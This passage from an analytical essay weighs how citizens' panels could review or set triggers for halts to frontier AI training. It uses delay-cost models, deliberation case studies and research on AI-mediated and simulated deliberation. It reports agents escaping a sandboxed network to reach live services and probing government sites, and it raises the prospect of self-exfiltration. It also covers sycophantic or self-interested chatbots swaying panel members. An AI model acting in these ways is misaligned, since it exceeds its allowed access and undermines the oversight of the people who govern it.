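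Critics reply that elections give everyone a regular part in politics and the right to stand for office. Under lottocracy, they argue, nearly everyone would have no part and even less reason to follow what the legislature did. Few people accept invitations to serve, often fewer than one in twenty for the larger assemblies, so the members may be more like one another than like the country as a whole. Guerrero also does not explain who would choose the experts. A lottocratic legislature for AI would therefore have the same weakness as a one-off panel, and it would also have the power to make law.

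The critics' most interesting objection is that lay review has little authority when the vote is split. Politicians can point out that voters chose them, but members chosen by lot can claim only that as a group they resemble the public, which gives no obvious reason to side with 60 members over the other 40. This seems too strong, because the majority in a fair sample is decent evidence of what an informed public would want. But the critics are right that a lottery does not give members the public's permission, which is different from evidence of what the public would want.

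Elected bodies are therefore the natural check on an expert panel's halt rulings. Legislators can change the trigger for a halt by law, and some already see secret intelligence. Voters can dismiss legislators, but this protection is limited because they cannot vote on a single halt separately from taxes and health care, and dismissing a government does not help if its mistake has already caused a catastrophe.

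The body with the best claim to decide may be the one people trust least. Elected officials came last in Fathom's ranking, at little more than half the figure for independent experts. An advisory panel could help to narrow that gap if elected officials still made the decision but had to explain any departure from the citizens' published view. This arrangement satisfies most of Lafont's objections and fits what people say they want. It would also expose officials to the anger seen in the Flemish experiment whenever they rejected the panel's view, though a government that ignores its citizens on such a question should probably face some consequences.

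### Whose acceptance a halt needs

The experiments measure public acceptance, but a halt would also need the cooperation of AI companies and perhaps of rival governments. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, extended the research on public opinion to AI regulation with an experiment in seven countries. It too measured only citizens' preferences, in this case between innovation and safety, between public oversight and self-regulation, and between national and international rules.

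A company obeys a halt if the law is clear and the penalties are large, not because it finds the process fair. It obeys more willingly if it believes that its competitors will stop too. A citizens' panel does not directly affect the clarity of the law, the penalties or that belief. It could also give the company another ground for a lawsuit. The US Constitution restricts who may appoint officials with significant federal power, and a court might rule that members picked by lottery could not lawfully exercise such power. A purely advisory panel would carry much less legal risk.

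Public acceptance could still influence companies indirectly. If voters supported a halt, Congress would find it harder to repeal the power to order one after a lobbying campaign, and a company that expected the power to last would have less reason to resist. This process would be slow and uncertain, and the experiments don't show how much a half-point rise in acceptance would influence a senator.

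Rival governments are even less like the people in these studies. A Chinese official deciding whether to slow down would want to know whether American developers had really stopped and how long they would stay stopped. One hundred Americans chosen by an American agency could not verify that the developers had stopped. They might help the halt last longer, because a president would find it politically harder to reverse a halt that ordinary citizens had publicly endorsed. But if the same citizens could lift the halt a few weeks later, the official would have less reason to rely on it.

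## How long lay review takes and where it could fit in a halt procedure

The panels in the earlier cases took between an afternoon and eight months to reach a verdict. Governments then took from a week to more than a year to act on it, and some never did. Times in the table are measured from the members' first meeting or, for Cambridge, from the board's appointment.

| Case | Start to verdict | Verdict to decision | Decision |
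|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, reactors, 2017 | 29 days | 7 days | President accepts the verdict |
| Cambridge, DNA research, 1976–77 | 137 days | 48 days | Council passes an ordinance |
| Taiwan, online information, 2024 | One afternoon | 111 days | Parliament passes the anti-fraud law |
| Ireland, abortion, 2016–18 | 190 days | 397 days | Voters approve the amendment |
| France, climate, 2019–21 | About 8 months | About 14 months | Climate law |
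| South Australia, nuclear waste, 2016 | More than 4 months | Until some time in 2017 | Premier drops the plan |
| Global Assembly, climate, 2021 | 72 days | – | None |
| Britain, climate, 2020 | About 4 months | – | None |

The time from verdict to decision depends mostly on how many people have to agree. President Moon could restart work on the reactors almost by himself, whereas the Irish proposal needed a parliamentary committee, a bill and a referendum. A regulator with the legal power to lift a halt could probably act as fast as Moon did.

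The table understates how long the panels took, because it mostly leaves out the time spent setting them up. South Korea suspended construction in July 2017, but the panel members did not meet until 16 September, so preparations took at least six weeks, longer than the panel itself. The Global Citizens' Assembly held its first session at least three and a half months after it began looking for local hosts.

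However, members spent little of that time in meetings. The Cambridge board heard testimony and deliberated for about 100 hours over 137 days. If it had sat eight hours a day, five days a week, like a trial jury, it would have finished in about two and a half weeks. Its members would have had less time to read and think between sessions, and their employers would have had to release them from work.

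### Two halts in 2026

Both of the best-documented AI halts of 2026 ended sooner than even the Korean panel would have finished. The first was a government order. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models, including to its own foreign-national employees (Mayer Brown, 2026, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*). Anthropic disabled access to both models. The department ended the order on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*), and Fable was available worldwide again by 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The models were unavailable for 19 days. The order restricted access to finished models and did not stop Anthropic from training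 new ones.

An official told Congress that other government agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the order either. A citizens' panel would have been far too slow to approve it beforehand, but could have asked afterwards what evidence had justified the order and why the danger had passed by 30 June.

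The second halt did stop training. On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to search an offline copy of the web found a gap in the company's network filters and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped that training run, then decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, or 11 days. The wider pause was probably shorter, at about six days, because Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided on it hours after disclosing other incidents on 25 September.

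OpenAI decided by itself when to stop and when to resume. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". President Trump said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Citizens could have done little to help find and close a gap in a network filter. They might have had more to say about how confident a company should be before it resumes, but they would have needed to say it before September.

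Pauses can also end in stages. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced the pause in August, its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, were still on hold while smaller ones continued. A regulator could likewise let low-risk work resume while citizens considered the rest, so a slow panel would delay less work.

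### Too slow, or usefully slow

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he thinks the whole of government has this problem with speed. He argues that in the several years Congress can take to pass a law, AI can go from an amusing toy to the equivalent of a country of geniuses. He worries that even the measures governments have begun to take are at least a year behind the technology.

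Amodei accepts that governments are often slow for good reasons, because they have grave powers and should not use them hastily. He also wants to give them a new power to block a model's release if its risks are unacceptable. Outside evaluators would test the largest models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. His own company would be subject to this power. He asks for safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and a lay review could be one of them, though he does not suggest it.

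DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, sees some delay as a benefit. It describes deliberation about AI as perhaps "an intentional way to slow things down just enough" to reach decisions that are legitimate and take safety into account. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how American doctors, patients and advocates redesigned the formula for allocating donated kidneys through repeated public consultation. Both doctors and patient groups praised the result, but the process took 20 years, and patients meanwhile waited for kidneys under rules that many people thought unfair.

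These views conflict less than they seem to, because the effect of a delay depends on who has to wait. A slow panel slows the technology if developers must wait for its decision before they train a more powerful system, which is what DemocracyNext has in mind. But if a regulator must wait for the panel before it can stop a dangerous run, the run continues in the meantime.

### What a week of waiting costs

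A simple model with illustrative numbers makes the difference clearer. Suppose experts rule that an AI system has reached the trigger for a halt, but the probability that the danger is real is only 0.2. If it is real, each week of continued training does society 100 units of harm. If it is not, each week of halted training does 10 units of harm through lost research and revenue. A citizens' panel takes 12 weeks to review the ruling.

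If training continues until the citizens ratify the halt, the expected cost of waiting is

0.2 × 100 × 12 = 240.

If the halt begins at once and the citizens deliberate while it is in force, the expected cost is

0.8 × 10 × 12 = 96.

Halting first is therefore much cheaper, even though the experts are probably wrong. More generally, let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *D* the weekly cost of a real danger and *H* the weekly cost of a needless halt. Halting first is cheaper whenever *pD* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which means whenever

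*p* > *H* / (*D* + *H*).

With these numbers the break-even probability is 10/110, or about 0.09, however long the review takes. A faster panel saves money, 20 units for each week cut if training continues and 8 if it stops, but it does not change which order is better.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that a real danger is ten times as bad as a needless halt. If the two were equally bad, halting first would be better only when the danger was more likely than not. Somebody has to decide how many lives at risk would justify delaying a medical discovery by a week, and an assembly could consider that question long before any ruling.

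The model leaves out several things, including the developer's loss when a halt is justified, which is as large as when it is not. Counting that loss raises the cost of halting first from 96 to 120 but barely changes the break-even probability, which rises from 0.09 to 0.10.

Panel error matters more. Suppose the panel is wrong with probability *e*, whether or not the danger is real, and its verdict applies for another 12 weeks. Releasing dangerous systems then adds 240*e* to the expected loss, and prolonging needless halts adds 96*e*, for a total of 336*e*. Without a review, continuing the halt for those 12 weeks would add 96. Review is therefore worthwhile only if the panel is wrong less than about 29% of the time. The imaginary panel of 101 people who all read one briefing was right 75% of the time, so it would only just qualify.

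Rivals who keep training can remove the advantage of halting before the review. If 60% of the danger would arrive anyway from developers the ruling did not cover, halting first leads to a loss of 144 from the remaining danger and 96 from needless halts. The total of 240 equals the loss from letting training continue. This is a good reason to apply halts to several developers at once, but it has little to do with whether citizens review them.

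In the model, the danger is also spread evenly over the weeks. If an AI system might copy itself out of the company's control on the second day, a verdict in the twelfth week would come too late, and halting first would be even more important. But a developer might try to avoid running a test if it knew that a bad result would stop its work immediately. A regulator could prevent this only by choosing the tests and their dates itself.

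### Comparing the designs

The next table applies the same invented costs to the main ways of involving citizens. The panel takes 12 weeks in every case except the last, where it takes three weeks because its members have already been recruited and briefed.

| Design | Expected cost while citizens deliberate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens set the trigger beforehand | 0 | The trigger may miss a new danger |
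| Training continues until citizens ratify the halt | 240 | The danger continues too |
| Provisional halt that lapses unless citizens ratify it | 96 | A late verdict restarts training |
| Halt, with later review by citizens | 96, or less if the experts lift it first | Much of the damage from a mistaken halt is already done |
| Citizens must consent before training resumes | 120 after repairs are complete | Every halt becomes a long one |
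| Provisional halt reviewed by a standing panel | 24 | Members may come to think like insiders |

Waiting for consent before training resumes does more harm because the repairs have already removed the danger, so every week of delay is a loss.

These costs don't show how much influence the citizens would have. In *Advisory, Collaborative and Scrutinizing Roles of Deliberative Mini-Publics*, Setälä (2021) distinguishes three roles for a panel. An advisory panel gives recommendations before a decision, a collaborative panel includes the decision-makers as members, and a scrutinising panel examines decisions that others have made. Setälä writes about elected politicians, but the roles also fit rulings by experts or a regulator.

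Citizens who set a trigger beforehand would usually be advisers. Denmark regularly used advisory panels for technical questions. Between 1987 and 2002, an independent public board held 22 "consensus conferences". At each, 14 citizens studied a subject such as genetic technology in farming and wrote a statement for parliament. In a survey, most members of parliament said they had read at least some of these statements. But they were free to ignore them, and Setälä considers advisory panels especially vulnerable to cherry-picking, in which politicians adopt only the recommendations they like. A regulator could easily adopt a panel's list of dangerous capabilities but ignore the level of risk it had recommended. Setälä suggests sending recommendations to a parliamentary committee, where panel members could comment on the politicians' reasoning before the decision.

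Whoever writes a trigger in advance also has to anticipate the danger. Amodei says Anthropic favoured transparency rules over stricter regulation in 2023 and 2024 because nobody yet knew exactly how the risks would appear, and a law might have missed the most serious ones. Letting experts revise the tests would reduce this problem, but citizens would still need to meet again when a new kind of harm appeared.

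In the collaborative role, citizens and experts would make the ruling together. This would be quick because the ruling would not have to go to a second body, and the citizens could question the experts' assumptions before the verdict. Setälä worries mainly that the professionals would dominate. Some evidence suggests that politicians did not dominate Ireland's Constitutional Convention, but mixed panels in Britain were less promising. Scientists discussing their own test results would have a much bigger advantage over lay members than politicians have in a debate on marriage. Citizens who had helped make the ruling also could not credibly review it later. A mixed panel would probably be more useful for drafting the trigger, when the scientists could explain which limits they could measure.

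Setälä finds the scrutinising role the most promising in principle, though it needs clearly defined rules and there are few working examples. One is in Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, where a permanent council of citizens chooses subjects for separate citizens' assemblies and then checks what parliament does with their proposals. Setälä also suggests that panels could review governments' emergency measures from the Covid pandemic to prepare for the next emergency. Reviewing a halt would be a similar task. Experts who knew that citizens would question them in public might also record their reasons more carefully when they made a ruling.

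A provisional halt would give the scrutinising panel more power, and the most important detail would be what happens if the panel misses its deadline. If the halt lapses, the developer benefits from every dispute over evidence or request for more time. If the halt continues, an official who wants to keep it could delay calling the panel. The law could address both problems by fixing the date of the first meeting, allowing one short extension and letting a court punish whichever side caused the delay. The halt should probably stay in force if the deadline passes, because in the model an extra week of halted training is a loss of 8 and an extra week of continued training is a loss of 20.

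Requiring lay consent before every resumption seems excessive. OpenAI paused twice in about three months, for roughly 25 days in total, and Condon reports that it expected to pause again. Two 12-week panels would have stretched those 25 days to at least 24 weeks. A company facing that delay might well stop making voluntary pauses. It would make more sense to require consent only after an official ruling that a system had crossed a trigger, and to let companies end voluntary pauses on their own.

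OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are organised arguments, backed by evidence, that the risks are acceptable. A citizens' panel could read a public version and ask whether the remaining risk was within the limit that citizens had set. However, OpenAI's safety case in September wrongly assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and a lay panel would have had little chance of noticing the mistake.

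A weaker version of consent would let citizens delay a resumption but not prevent it. Some theorists want a second chamber of parliament, chosen by lot, with this kind of power over laws, as Setälä explains. For a halt, the panel might delay resumption once, for three weeks, while the regulator answered its objections in public. In the model, this would mean a loss of 30 units instead of 120. It would also avoid the hardest problem of legitimacy, because citizens could never force a dangerous system back into training.

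Several of these designs could work together, with an assembly setting the trigger, experts ordering an immediate halt, and a standing panel reviewing the halt within a few weeks. But if the same citizens wrote the trigger and then reviewed its use, they might be reluctant to admit that they had written it badly. Ostbelgien avoids some of this problem by separating its permanent council from the assemblies that write proposals.

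### Faster panels

Meeting online removes travel, which helps a national panel more than it helps a city board. Organizers still have to recruit and brief members, and the Global Assembly, which met online, took 72 days to complete its 68 hours of sessions. Taiwan needed only an afternoon, mainly because it asked members only to rate prepared options. Such ratings might be enough to find out whether people accept a general principle, but not whether an evaluator has interpreted a test correctly.

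AI can help a group draft an agreed text faster. The best-known system is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question. A language model then drafts perhaps 32 possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings like votes in an election and shows the group the winner. Members write criticisms, the system produces revised statements in the same way, and the members choose between the old version and the new one.

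A round takes about 15 minutes for each question. Tessler and colleagues report that the system produced its statements in seconds, while human mediators took several minutes, and that participants preferred the system's statements. Groups were also less divided afterwards. The system's first statements gave majority and minority views roughly proportional weight, but those it produced after receiving criticisms gave minorities more than a proportional share. Whether that is a fault depends on the task. On a halt panel, a dissenting minority might have spotted a real flaw, but a developer could also complain that the published text overstated the doubts.

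The time saved would be modest. The Cambridge board spent 75 of its 100 hours hearing testimony, so using AI to eliminate all the other work would have saved only 25 hours. The Habermas Machine does not gather evidence or question witnesses, and Tessler and colleagues leave tasks such as managing live discussion to people or other systems.

There is also a limit to how much time a panel should save. In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) support using AI in deliberation but argue that deliberation is inherently slow. They say people need time to understand other perspectives and revise their beliefs, and that shortening this work removes much of the point. They would use AI to help people find and understand information, and leave the thinking to the people. For a halt panel, AI might provide translation, plain-language summaries and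 a searchable record of testimony.

Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, warns that automated summaries tend to lose uncommon views and make people sound more united than they are. If 10,000 people commented on a transport plan and 200 described its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood, a summary might fold their point into a general category or drop it. In evidence about an AI model, the uncommon view might belong to the one scientist who thinks the test was faulty. Weinberg also notes that there is no international standard for AI tools in public deliberation, so a regulator would have no accepted way to show that its tool was fair. An easy precaution would be to let every witness and panel member check how the summary treated their contribution.

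### Simulated citizens

The fastest panel would consist of AI agents given the characteristics of real citizens, which could debate and reach a verdict within hours of a halt ruling. Jang and colleagues tested this idea against the Korean deliberative poll on the two reactors. They took the records of 498 people from the original survey, matched to the panel by sex, age and initial opinion, and gave each agent one respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. They tried six language models. The agents stated their opinions, read summaries of both sides' arguments, and then debated for three rounds in groups of six.

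Among those who chose a side, the agents' initial support for resuming construction ranged from 29% to 89% depending on the model, compared with 57% in the real panel. After the debate it ranged from 31% to 49%, while the real panel finished at 59%. All six simulations therefore reached the opposite verdict from the citizens, and a government that had relied on any of them would have abandoned the two reactors.

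The debates seem to have mattered little. When the researchers let each agent see only its own earlier remarks, the final results differed from those of the debates by at most nine percentage points. Agents were less likely to change sides when the researchers attributed an argument to another participant than when they gave no source. When told that the same argument was their own previous remark, between 81% and 93% of agents changed sides. A transcript of such a debate could look like agents persuading each other when very little of that was happening.

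All six models correctly said, when asked directly, that the Korean panel had recommended resuming construction, so the problem was not that they didn't know the facts. The comparison puts the agents at a slight disadvantage, because the real panel had three days with experts and moderators. But the agents' answers were already far from those of the real respondents before any discussion, and on AI halts there would be no real panel to check them against.

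Jang and colleagues see a more modest use for simulated debates: bringing out arguments for people to consider. An organiser could run one on the night of a ruling, collect the objections and ask the experts to answer them in the briefing. That might save a few days of preparation, and the members could ignore any silly objections.

### Chatbots and persuasion

Panel members would probably consult chatbots whether or not the organisers provided them. Members who studied at home for a month, as the Korean panel did, could ask ChatGPT or Claude whether a halt was justified, and the company under review might have built the chatbot. Members who pasted in confidential test results would also be giving them to an AI company.

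In tests by Hewitt and colleagues, conversations with chatbots tended to move opinions in the same direction as deliberative polls did. That is somewhat reassuring, but the tests covered ordinary policy questions. A chatbot's maker has far more to gain from people's answers about a halt to its own training, so similar results on taxes or energy would not show that its chatbot was neutral about the halt.

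Chatbots could decide a close case by shifting support slightly. If the public were evenly split and the panel were 150 people chosen at random, a shift of five percentage points toward lifting a halt would raise the chance of a majority for lifting it from about 47% to about 87%. If lifting the halt required 60% of the votes, the same shift would raise the chance from under 1% to about one in eight. The higher requirement protects only against manipulation in favor of lifting a halt, since a shift the other way would make a needless halt harder to lift.

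Chatbots can manipulate members without anyone intending it. Enríquez and colleagues list sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, among the main dangers of using AI in deliberation. In an evening's conversation, a chatbot might assure a member who distrusted the experts that they were right to, and assure another who feared the model that the fear was justified. Both would return the next morning more certain of their views and disagreeing more. Weinberg adds that tailoring background material to each person can leave people in the same discussion working from different facts.

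Organisers could offer one shared assistant that answers only from the evidence the panel has heard, and publish its instructions and a record of its answers. No company with a stake in the ruling should supply it. The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built, would be an awkward choice for a panel reviewing a Google model, however fair its statements were. Organisers could not stop members from using other chatbots at home, but members would have fewer evenings to do so if the panel sat full-time for two or three weeks instead of meeting over several months.
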